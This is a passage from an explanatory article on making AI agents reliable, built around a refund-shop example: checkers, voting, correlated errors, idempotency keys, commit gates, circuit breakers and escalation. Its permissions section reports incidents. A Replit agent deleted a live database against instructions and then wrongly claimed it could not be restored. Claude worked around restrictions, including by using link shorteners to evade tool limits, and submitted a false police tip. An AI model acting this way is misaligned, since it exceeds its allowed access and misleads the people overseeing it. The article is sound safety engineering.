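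Checkers also reject good work. At the 2% false-flag rate of the AI judge described earlier, staff receive 99 false alarms a day along with the 45 real failures. At $1 per review, the 144 flags cost $144, and preventing 45 failures saves $1,935. On these figures, reviews would cost less than they save until the checker flagged about 38% of correct refunds, but many customers would face delays in receiving correct refunds long before the rate got that high.

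False alarms become more common when several checkers must all approve. With three independent checkers that each flag 2% of correct refunds, the shop would hold up 5.9% of them, or 291 a day. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a system searched for a proof of an open mathematical problem and accepted one only if three models approved it. In 10 of 12 reviews, one of the models returned an error or an unreadable answer. The software recorded this as a rejection, so no proof could have passed. The runs finished normally, so nothing alerted the researchers.

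In three of the 12 reviews, Gemini 3.1 Pro approved an attempt that GPT-5.4 rejected. A system with Gemini as its only checker would have announced a solution three times. No expert has judged those three attempts, but the case shows why Xu and colleagues value disagreement between checkers. They also recommend that software record "no answer" separately from "rejected".

### Code, a second model or the agent itself

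The most dependable check is usually ordinary code that compares the result with the system's records. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested such code and an AI judge against human verdicts on 120 software tasks. The code agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, while the judge agreed with it on 95. The code could read the exact state of each application, but the judge had to infer it from partial evidence, which can make a near miss look like success.

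Advani found a similar weakness in five AI judges that read records of τ²-bench runs and tried to tell false claims of success from real successes. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. When both flagged the same number of runs, the classifier caught four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge.

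The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. A classifier also needs examples to learn from, and Advani had 616 false successes to use. The refund shop finds about 0.6 silent failures a day in its 100 random audits, so it would need almost three years to collect as many.

Code that reads only the final records can't detect a skipped identity check, and such violations seem to be common. Advani reports that *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found procedural violations in 27–78% of the τ-bench runs that had counted as successes. An AI judge identified the violations, and 89.3% of the 150 assessments that the researchers reviewed by hand were right. A judge may therefore be more useful for checking a conversation against a specific rule than for deciding whether the whole task succeeded.

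A check written by an AI model can be wrong. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write checks for 222 agent tasks and tried the checks on 4,993 hidden test cases. The checks were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Most of the wrongful rejections analysed came from checks that rejected every solution. The models often missed this because they tested their checks on solutions that shared the checks' mistaken assumption, or never confirmed that a correct solution would pass. The shop should try each new check on several correct refunds, including unusual ones, before relying on it.

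People should also decide in advance which rules code can check. Code can check that a refund is no larger than the original payment, but deciding whether a photograph shows damage or ordinary wear takes judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested whether models could make this distinction for 73 rules from a credit company's agent. The models agreed on the obvious cases and made the same mistakes on the hard ones, where they tended to overstate what code could check. Because only 24 of the rules required judgment, the size of this error is less certain than its direction.

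The simplest check is to have the agent review its own answer, but this provides no new evidence. Li (2026) asked three models to re-examine their wrong answers to school maths problems in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. A DeepSeek model that had solved 94% of the problems corrected only 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which had made many more errors, corrected 27% and 29%.

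Li suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to fix. That is plausible, but the DeepSeek result rests on only 30 errors, so the model's true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%. All three models are old, and Li tested self-correction only on wrong answers, so we can't tell how many right answers a second look would make wrong. For the refund agent, reading the payment record after step 10 is a better self-check, because the record may contradict the agent's own account of what it did.

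### A million steps without an error

Voting can make failures very rare when mistakes are random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg when needed and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier research, leading models rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks when they wrote out the whole solution.

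MAKER makes a fresh call to a model for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the position that results. For each move, the system does the following:

1. It asks for an answer several times.
2. It discards answers that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.
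3. It counts each remaining answer as a vote, and keeps asking until one answer leads every other by k votes.
4. It passes the winning position on to the next call.

The researchers discarded odd answers because they were often a sign of confused reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding malformed answers instead of repairing them also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

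Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of moves and chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, because it would be the cheapest of the commercial models for the whole task. With k set to 3, MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The great majority of moves needed only a few votes, though one took 18 rounds.

To see why such a small lead is enough, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that every wrong vote goes to the same alternative, which is the worst case. Take any series of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping the right votes with the wrong ones gives a mirror-image series in which the wrong answer wins. Whatever its length, the original series is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Those are therefore the odds that the right answer wins,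 and its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

The chance of completing the whole task is this number multiplied by itself once for every step. With an error rate of 0.2% per vote, 20 disks give these results:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision at each step | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 500 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% |
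| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 99.998% |

Right votes are 499 times as common as wrong ones here, so requiring one more vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 499 times rarer. The system can then handle a task 499 times as long with the same overall chance of success, which means the required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each step takes only slightly more than k votes on average. MAKER's million moves should need about 3.2 million votes, and 500 million moves would need about four votes each.

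A weaker model needs a larger lead, k. If 10% of votes are wrong, k would have to be 9 for a 99% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle. If one wrong answer tends to get more votes than the right one, a larger k makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

If the refund agent's failures were all random slips, at a rate of one in 1,200 steps, requiring a lead of two votes would cut them from 50 a day to one every 24 days. The shop would pay for about twice as many model calls. But if 40 of the 50 failures come from requests that the agent always gets wrong, voting won't remove those 40, because the agent's copies will outvote the right answer or never produce it.

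### Tasks without clean small steps

Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Every prompt included the strategy, so the model never had to work out a plan. Each move had one correct answer, software could check whether answers matched exactly, and the moves were similar enough to estimate the error rate from a small sample. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test execution alone. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the system also had to break the task into steps, but leave broader use to future work.

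The steps also have to be small for voting to be affordable. At an error rate of 0.2% per move, a single call that produced 1,000 moves would get them all right only about 13.5% of the time, so matching answers would be rare. A refund has 12 fairly small steps, but some of them are hard to vote on. Five copies of the agent might write five different, equally good messages to the customer. The copies can vote on the refund amount, but only one of them should send the payment.

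Splitting a task adds another source of error because each call depends on what the previous one passed on. Anchan and Sen calculate that in a million-step task, each handoff can have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of losing something essential. MAKER meets this condition by passing on the position of every disk, but most office tasks have no such complete description. If each of the 11 handoffs in a refund had a 0.1% chance of losing a necessary detail, this alone would spoil about 1.1% of refunds, more than the agent gets wrong now.

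Splitting can still help on less tidy work. Anchan and Sen gave the small model gpt-oss-20b simulated account ledgers with 20, 50 or 100 transactions, some of which referred back to earlier ones. A chain of fresh agents, each handling five transactions, did better than a single agent at all three lengths. They had predicted this from separate measurements of how much accuracy falls as the text grows and how much is lost at each handoff. They also predicted that splitting would start to help at about ten transactions, but they didn't test ledgers that short, so the experiment doesn't show whether splitting would help with a 12-step task.

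### Models that make the same mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, so their votes are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined existing results for more than 400 entries across two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

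This affects AI judges as well as voters. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. The nine judges came from seven model families and decided, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. With n judges and an average correlation r between their errors,

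effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6 (1 divided by the correlation). The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. People often disagree about the kind of sentences being judged, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings.

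Results from online retail are more encouraging. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels. Together they outperformed every individual judge, although they too were worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

Choosing a checker from another model family may not help much either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is

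p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Across 15 models with downloadable weights, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Those figures come from one way of reading the models' internal activity. With another method, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates also mattered, and a checker from another family is no improvement if it makes more mistakes.

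Suppose the refund shop adds a second agent that also fails 1% of the time. The two agents work out every refund separately, and the shop sends any disagreement to staff. If the agents failed independently, both would be wrong about once every two days. If their failures had a correlation of 0.26, both would be wrong on about 13 refunds a day, and at 0.36, on about 18. Refunds differ from factual claims, so the shop would have to measure its own correlation. The shop would still catch some of these shared failures, because two agents that are both wrong may propose different amounts.

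### A ceiling on every vote

If every model in a group gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 competition maths problems, all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy. The best single model scored 83.6%, so voting could add at most 11.2 percentage points.

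Seventeen failures give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%, and some may come from faulty questions or grading errors. Chen found a similar pattern on a harder set of maths problems and on programming tasks. On multiple-choice science questions, the ceiling seemed to disappear, since each of the 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one model. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of them, every model failed on 10. When many models choose from a short list, one will often be right by luck. A refund amount isn't chosen from a short list, so multiple-choice results could make the shop too optimistic.

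Correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine this ceiling. For example, three models might each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, with two errors in common between every pair. The ceiling is 98% if all the pairs share the same two errors, but 100% if each pair shares a different two, because then at least one model is right on every question. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases. In Chen's maths data, a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.3% of problems, less than half the true figure.

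Reaching the ceiling is harder still, because it requires knowing which model to believe. In the example with a 100% ceiling, a majority vote could fail on six questions, since two of the three models are wrong on each. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On the harder of two question sets, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group, because two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. But when Chen combined models of similar accuracy, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best model by about 2.7 points.

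Anchan and Sen show how shared failures limit a vote among equally good voters. In their simplest case, all the voters give the same verdict with probability r, as if they had copied it from one another, and otherwise vote independently. If each is wrong with probability e, the failure rate of the majority vote approaches

r × e

as the number of voters grows. At a 1% error rate and a correlation of 0.26, it can't fall below 0.26%, or 13 failed refunds a day, even with 1,000 voters. Other patterns of shared failure can have the same pairwise correlation and a higher or lower floor. For a 5.5% error rate and a correlation of 0.12, for example, the simplest case gives a floor of 0.7%, but the true floor could be anywhere from zero to 3.1%.

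### Eleven voters and a correlation of 0.99

When the correlation between voters' errors is about 0.99, a majority vote should be hardly better than a single voter, because the voters almost always succeed or fail together. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) contradicts this. It proposes majority votes among cheap models to reach 3.4 errors per million actions, a standard from manufacturing, and states that eleven voters with a 5% error rate can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99.

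Their own formula confirms this. It puts the vote's failure rate at no more than

(1 − r) × failure rate of an independent vote + r × e.

Eleven independent voters, each with a 5% error rate, would reach a wrong majority about 5.8 times per million. If all eleven voters gave the same answer 99% of the time (r = 0.99), the majority would be wrong in about 0.99 × 5%, or 4.95%, of cases, which is more than 14,000 times the target.

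Patel and colleagues made an algebra mistake when calculating the highest tolerable correlation. Setting their formula equal to the target and solving for r gives 1 minus the expression they report. For eleven voters, the correct answer is below zero because even with no correlation, the error rate of 5.8 per million exceeds the target. Thirteen voters would meet the target only if the correlation were below about 0.00005.

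Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families, far lower than in the other studies. Even with that low correlation, their formula allows a failure rate of 0.4% with thirteen voters, or 4,000 per million. They report 3.4 failures per million in three business applications, but by the rule of three, it would take about 880,000 actions without an error to show that the rate is no higher. They acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias that all the agents share.

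Their method is still useful for a more modest target. With a correlation of 0.08, five voters would cut a 5% error rate to about 0.5%. Eight more would cut it only to 0.4%, so the shop would do better to spend that money on a different kind of check.

### Checks that use different evidence

One alternative to counting votes is to compare the voters' reasons. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, had a model find the point where several agents' reasoning diverged and compare the arguments on each side. In tests with small models, this was on average about 3 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. It can select a correct answer that only a minority of agents gave, but it doesn't help when all the agents make the same mistake, because there are no opposing arguments to compare.

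A checker that consults another source can catch some of those shared mistakes. For example, code that reads the current refund policy from the shop's main database could catch a refund amount based on an outdated copy. Another check could compare delivery dates to find the mismatch that indicates the wrong blender.

Two checkers that each miss 10% of failures would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, leaving the shop with one undetected failure every two days. If they missed the same failures, the shop would still have five a day. The shop can measure the overlap by running both checkers on 400 past failures. Each should miss about 40, and if their misses are independent, about four should get past both.

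## How can an agent fail without doing much damage?

Some failures get past every retry, vote and check, so the shop also has to limit the harm each one can do. An agent fails gracefully if a person or a program notices the failure, the agent stops, the effects stay small, and the shop can undo them. Many failures meet only some of these conditions. For example, when the agent refunds the wrong blender, the effect is small and the shop could correct it, but nobody notices.

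Engineers can build in these properties in several ways, and one example failure is enough to compare them. At step 10, the agent asks the payment system to refund $90. The payment system sends the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent retries, the customer may be refunded twice.

### Paying exactly once

The usual remedy is a unique request key, which lets the payment system recognise a repeated request:

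1. Before paying, the shop's software creates a key for this refund and saves it.
2. It sends the key with the payment request.
3. The payment system pays the customer and stores the key with the result.
4. After the timeout, the software sends the same request with the same key.
5. The payment system finds the key, sends no more money and returns the stored result.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, tested such keys on a real database by cutting the connection just after a change had gone through. With keys, none of 96 repeated requests took effect twice. Without them, one of the three kinds of task produced duplicates, while the database's own rules blocked them in the other two.

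Each refund needs its own key, which the agent reuses on every retry. If the agent creates a new key for each try, the payment system will treat every retry as a new refund. But if the key is the order number, a customer who returns a blender and a kettle from the same order will be refunded for only one of them. The payment system also has to support keys and store them for as long as a retry might arrive. If the agent decides to refund the wrong item, the key only prevents that refund from being issued twice.

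The shop also needs to keep the key if the agent's computer crashes during the timeout. A *checkpoint* is a saved record of how far a task has got. A replacement agent can read it and continue from step 10 instead of repeating the first nine, which also removes the risk that it will choose a different order. If the software saves only after the payment, a crash between the payment and the save leaves no record that any money was sent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a design in which the agent records what it is about to do, with the key, before it does it. The replacement finds the unfinished payment and repeats it with the same key.

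Checkpoints save mistakes as well as progress, and the saved facts can go out of date, so an agent that resumes the next morning should check the order again. The original agent may also still be running slowly, leaving two agents working on the same refund. Jarmak handles this with a number that increases each time a task passes to another agent, and the payment software rejects any request with an old number.

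If the retry times out too, the software puts the case in a queue, labelled "payment unknown", with its key and amount. It then checks the payment system for that key every few minutes until it finds out whether the payment went through. If the label said "payment failed", an employee who read it would probably pay again. The customer has to wait, and somebody must be responsible for the queue, because a case that nobody opens is no better than a silent failure.

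### Undoing earlier steps

Nine of the agent's 12 steps only read records or work something out, so there is nothing to undo if the task stops there. But suppose the shop adds two steps before the payment, one to cancel the blender's warranty and one to take back the loyalty points the customer earned by buying it. If the payment system then refuses the refund because the customer's card account has closed, the customer has lost the warranty and the points and received nothing.

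The computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a solution for long database tasks in *Sagas* (1987). They split the task into short steps and gave each one a compensating action that undoes it. With T for a step and C for its compensating action, the system ensures that one of two things happens:

T₁, T₂, … Tₙ, or T₁, … Tⱼ, Cⱼ, … C₁.

If a step fails, the system reverses the completed steps, starting with the latest. In the shop, it would give back the points and then reinstate the warranty.

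After a timeout, the shop must find out whether the $90 went out before it undoes the earlier steps. If the payment went through, undoing them would leave the customer with the money, the points and the warranty. In that case, it is usually better to retry the record update at step 11 until it works than to ask the customer for the money back.

A compensating action doesn't always restore the original state. The customer might have placed another order in the meantime and been unable to use the missing points. Developers also have to write and test an undo action for every step, and those actions need their own keys because they can fail or run twice. The shop can reduce this work by putting the steps that are hardest to undo last.

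### Checking a change before it happens

The shop can try to stop a bad change before it happens with a *commit gate*, software that sits between the agent and the system it would change. The gate approves the agent's proposal, blocks it or passes it to a person. If the agent reacts to the timeout by proposing a second refund under a new key, the gate can check for an earlier payment and block the proposal if it finds one.

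This works only if the gate has good information. Zheng and colleagues tested gates on 2,880 simulated scenarios in which agents proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing someone's access rights. They introduced faults such as out-of-date data and let a proposal go ahead only if it passed both of two checks. The table shows the share of unsafe proposals that got through.

| | Both checks use data from the same source | One check uses an independent source |
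|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

On average, switching to an independent source lowered the share by 41 percentage points, compared with 11 for switching to a second model. If the refund agent reads a copy of the payment records that updates every hour, a gate that reads the same copy won't find the $90 payment either, whichever model it uses. The gate should query the payment system directly.

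When every source was out of date, even two models with separate sources approved 41.4% of unsafe proposals. In another test, on financial questions, an independent source no longer helped. One checking model rejected every answer, and the other approved slightly more wrong answers when it had the correct data than when it didn't. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, and Zheng and colleagues chose the fault rates themselves, so the ranking of the methods is more useful than the percentages.

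Letting the agent reconsider can't replace the gate. In 192 cases where agents had proposed something unsafe, the researchers showed them data from the independent source and let them try again. About 70% of the new proposals were still unsafe. The gate must also block the actions it rejects. Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection without blocking the action.

Even a correct check can be out of date a second later. Suppose the blender customer phones the shop while the agent's request is waiting. A clerk sees no refund on file and issues one by hand. The gate checked for a refund before the clerk issued one, so it also lets the agent's payment through. The request key doesn't prevent the second payment, because the clerk's payment has a different key.

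The payment software can prevent this by making the check and the payment a single operation that nothing can interrupt. It pays only if this refund and all earlier ones add up to no more than the customer paid. Zheng and colleagues tested such a guard on a working database while another program changed the data between the check and the action. In 36 of these runs, each method that relied only on models' checks made the same 12 unsafe changes. A guard that covered some of the conditions let through nine, while one that covered all of them let through none in the whole set of 216 runs, and 81% of tasks still finished safely. These guards take milliseconds, but they can enforce only conditions that the database can test, such as the total refunded, and not whether a jar arrived cracked.

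### Instructions and permissions

An agent that can't finish a task in the normal way may look for another way. If the card refund times out, the refund agent might try a bank transfer or issue store credit, and the customer could be paid twice. The simplest protection is to give the agent no access to bank transfers or store credit. It needs permission to read one customer's orders and to refund the card that paid for them, but not to delete orders, change the refund policy or raise its own limits. A person will then have to handle some valid requests, such as a refund to a customer whose card has expired.

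In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and got it back. Nothing had limited the effects of the agent's mistake, because it had permission to alter live data, but the data survived because the deletion could be undone. Replit later separated developers' test databases from live ones.

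Jarmak describes a database incident in which the agent had access to both the original data and the recovery data, and points out that a warning in the prompt doesn't limit what an agent is able to do. The shop should keep its backups where the agent's login doesn't work.

Claude also failed to stop at a restriction in most of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic described most of this behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to Fortune's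 *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic said that the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it was changing its training to make them less likely.

One agent's mistake went unnoticed for over two months. On July 18, in an automated test on randomly chosen websites, Claude Haiku 4.5 opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

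The false homicide tip that Claude sent to Philadelphia police did little harm because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic could not have counted on the website to do this. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the test instructions banned logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't ban submitting forms. A browsing tool that could read pages but not submit forms would have prevented the tip, however Claude interpreted "destructive".

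Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, requires the company's models to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). It also bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version from 2027, so nobody knows how well models will follow it.

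The rule makes sense for the refund shop because an employee can finish a stopped refund in a few minutes, while a workaround may cost the shop much more. But the rule works only when the agent's instructions forbid the action. Nothing in Claude's instructions ruled out form submissions, so a model that followed them to the letter might still have sent the tip.

Software can also stop an agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have flagged the Philadelphia tip, because the test allowed Claude to visit the website.

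Caps limit the damage when an agent misuses a permission it does need. The payment software's limit on each order would also stop the $9,000 refund for a blender. An hourly cap on total refunds would limit the damage from a fault that affects many orders. If refunds average $60, the agent pays out about $12,500 an hour, so a cap of $25,000 would leave room for busy hours and limit the loss in each hour that a fault continues. The shop would need to raise the cap in January, or customers returning presents would have to wait for their refunds.

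### Halting every run

In response to its October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A *circuit breaker* does something similar automatically. It stops the agent from taking new requests once the number of failures reaches a threshold. After a pause, it lets a few requests through and resumes normal service if they succeed.

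One timeout won't trip the breaker. But if the payment system is timing out for everybody, the breaker keeps the agent from creating hundreds of payments with unknown results and gives the system a chance to recover. With three retries per request, the payment system could receive four times its usual traffic, and Jarmak notes that such retries add load just when capacity has fallen.

To choose a threshold, suppose that the shop's 50 daily failures come at an even rate of λ = 2.08 an hour, that they are independent, and that the shop learns of each one at once. The Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly j failures in an hour:

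λʲ × e^(−λ) / j!

The chance of eight or more failures in an hour is 0.14%, so a breaker set at eight would halt a normally working agent about once a month if it runs around the clock. The table compares this threshold with two others and shows how long the breaker would take to react to a fault that starts at the beginning of an hour.

| Failures in an hour that trigger a halt | False halts | Delay if 8% of refunds fail | Delay if 2% of refunds fail |
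|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | one every 2 days | 22 minutes | 4 hours |
| 8 | one a month | 29 minutes | 16 hours |
| 10 | one every 21 months | 36 minutes | 4 days |

If someone needs half an hour to investigate each halt, a false halt delays about 100 refunds. Lowering the threshold from ten to six prevents only about four failures from the severe fault, which hardly justifies a false halt every two days, but it prevents nearly 190 from the milder fault.

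The shop can catch the milder fault with fewer false halts by adding a second breaker that counts failures over a whole day. If set at 75 failures, it would halt a healthy agent about once in five years. If the failure rate doubled at midnight, the count would reach 75 by about six in the evening. The hourly breaker, set at ten failures, could then deal with sudden faults.

Both breakers count only the failures the shop knows about. If 60% of failures are silent, the breakers normally count only 20 a day, so their thresholds have to be lower. A fault that causes only silent failures, such as a database that returns half of each customer's orders, would never trip either breaker. To catch such a fault, the shop could watch the average refund or the share of requests the agent approves, and halt the agent if either changes sharply.

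A four-hour halt leaves about 830 requests in the queue, and an agent that then works at twice its usual speed needs another four hours to catch up. In the meantime, a simpler fallback written in fixed code could acknowledge each message and give a date for a reply, or refund undamaged returns under $20 once the warehouse has scanned them. A fallback must not depend on the part that has failed, so this one can't pay refunds while the payment system is down. The shop should also switch it on occasionally when nothing is wrong, so that its first test doesn't come during an emergency.

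### What nobody can undo

Some effects are permanent. If the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the shop can apologise and ask the stranger to delete it, but can't make the stranger forget it. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that a refund is on its way, a correction may not restore the customer's trust. If detectives had spent a week on the false tip, they couldn't have recovered that time.

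A delay can keep an action reversible for a while. If the shop held every refund for an hour before releasing the money, a breaker set at ten failures would trip about 36 minutes into the severe fault, while all of the roughly 125 refunds since the fault began were still on hold. Staff could cancel the wrong ones without recovering any money. Customers would barely notice the extra hour, since card refunds usually take days to arrive. The hold would not help with a silent error that takes 60 days to discover.

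The best protection against leaks is to give the agent less data. To write the message at step 12, it needs only the customer's name, the amount and the date. If the software passes on nothing else, the message can't contain another customer's order history. Letting the agent open only one account at a time, rather than search the whole customer database, limits an accidental leak to one customer's data.

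### When safeguards cause failures

Every safeguard sometimes stops work that was fine, and the delays add up when several are used. In Zheng and colleagues' database test, adding a vote between two models to a partial guard cut unsafe changes from 13.0% of runs to 2.8%. It also cut the share of tasks completed safely from 81% to 41%, largely because one of the models rejected almost every change of a certain type. In their simulations, one of the safest methods made unsafe changes in 0.8% of cases but sent 56% of cases to a person. At that rate, the refund shop would send about 2,800 requests a day to a person.

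Safeguards can also interfere with each other. If the circuit breaker counts every timed-out attempt, a request that fails four times and then succeeds adds four failures to the count, and three such requests in an hour would halt the agent. The breaker should count failed requests instead. A restriction that blocks legitimate work may encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent, since Claude's workarounds came when it couldn't complete a task as given. An agent with no approved way to report "I can't finish this" has more reason to look for a workaround.

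The shop should therefore start with safeguards that cost little and rarely block a correct refund, such as request keys and a guard in the payment software. Zheng and colleagues found no benefit from extra model checks where the database could test every condition. Slower checks are better kept for decisions that code can't make.

The shop can test the safeguards by causing failures on purpose. Jarmak recommends stopping an agent at five points in a task, including after an outside action takes effect but before the agent records it. On a test copy of its systems, the shop could shut down the agent just after it sends the $90, start a replacement, and check that the customer is paid once and that the order record matches.

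## When should an agent hand a task to a person?

A person needs to handle the refunds that the agent can't finish and some that it could finish but would probably get wrong. Passing a task or decision from the agent to a person is called *escalation*. The shop can't afford to escalate all 5,000 requests a day, so it needs a way to tell which are risky and a rule for choosing which to escalate.

### When a review is worth its cost

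Let p be the chance that the agent has got a particular task wrong, C the cost of a failure, r the cost of a review, and h the share of failures that reviewers catch and correct. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p × C. If a person reviews the task first, the shop pays r and still suffers the failures that the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper when

p × C > r + p × (1 − h) × C,

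which simplifies to

p > r / (h × C).

Suppose a review costs $4 because an employee has to repeat the agent's search for the order. If a wrong refund costs $200 and reviewers catch 80% of failures, a review saves money only when the chance of a wrong refund is above 4 / (0.8 × 200), or 2.5%. The average refund has a 1% chance of being wrong, so reviewing every refund would lose money.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a reviewer who is always right. With such a reviewer, the threshold would be 2%. If reviewers caught only 40% of failures, the threshold would rise to 5%, so fewer tasks would be worth sending to them.

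When a person takes over the whole task instead of checking the agent's answer, the shop pays r and still faces the person's own error rate, e, so it should escalate when p is above e + r / C. If clerks get 2% of refunds wrong, the threshold is 4%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for an AI model that can pass its work to a more reliable one. It also counts the cost of the steps the first model would still have to run, which slightly favors escalating early.

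### How many tasks to keep

Under selective automation, the agent completes the tasks it is likely to get right and people handle the rest. Suppose the shop flags 5% of its requests for review, or 250 a day, and these contain 60% of the failures. The flagged group then has 30 failures, and 20 remain among the 4,750 requests the agent keeps, an error rate of 0.42%. Reviewers catch 24 of the 30 flagged failures, so 26 get through in total. The reviews cost $1,000 a day and prevent $4,800 in losses.

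Flagging more requests lowers the error rate on the rest, but each extra batch contains fewer failures. The shop's figures might look like this:

| Requests flagged | Failures among them | Failures left with the agent | Error rate on requests it keeps | Failure rate in the batch just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 1% | |
| 50 | 15 | 35 | 0.71% | 30% |
| 250 | 30 | 20 | 0.42% | 7.5% |
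| 500 | 36 | 14 | 0.31% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 8 | 0.20% | 1.2% |

The shop should compare the 2.5% threshold with the last column. If it flags 500 requests, the second 250 have a failure rate of only 2.4%, so reviewing them costs $1,000 and saves $960, even though the average failure rate across all 500 is 7.2%.

### Why ranking matters more than accurate percentages

If an agent states 99% confidence on every refund, no threshold can separate the refunds it should keep from those it should escalate, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated. If it escalates refunds with more than a 2.5% chance of error, it keeps all 5,000. If the threshold is 0.5%, it escalates all 5,000.

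Another agent might state 60% confidence on the 250 risky refunds and 80% on the others. It is very poorly calibrated, since the true success rates are 88% and 99.6%. But the shop can look up how often past refunds with each stated figure went wrong, and apply the threshold to those rates instead. This corrects the poor calibration, but it can't show which of two refunds is riskier if the agent gave both the same number.

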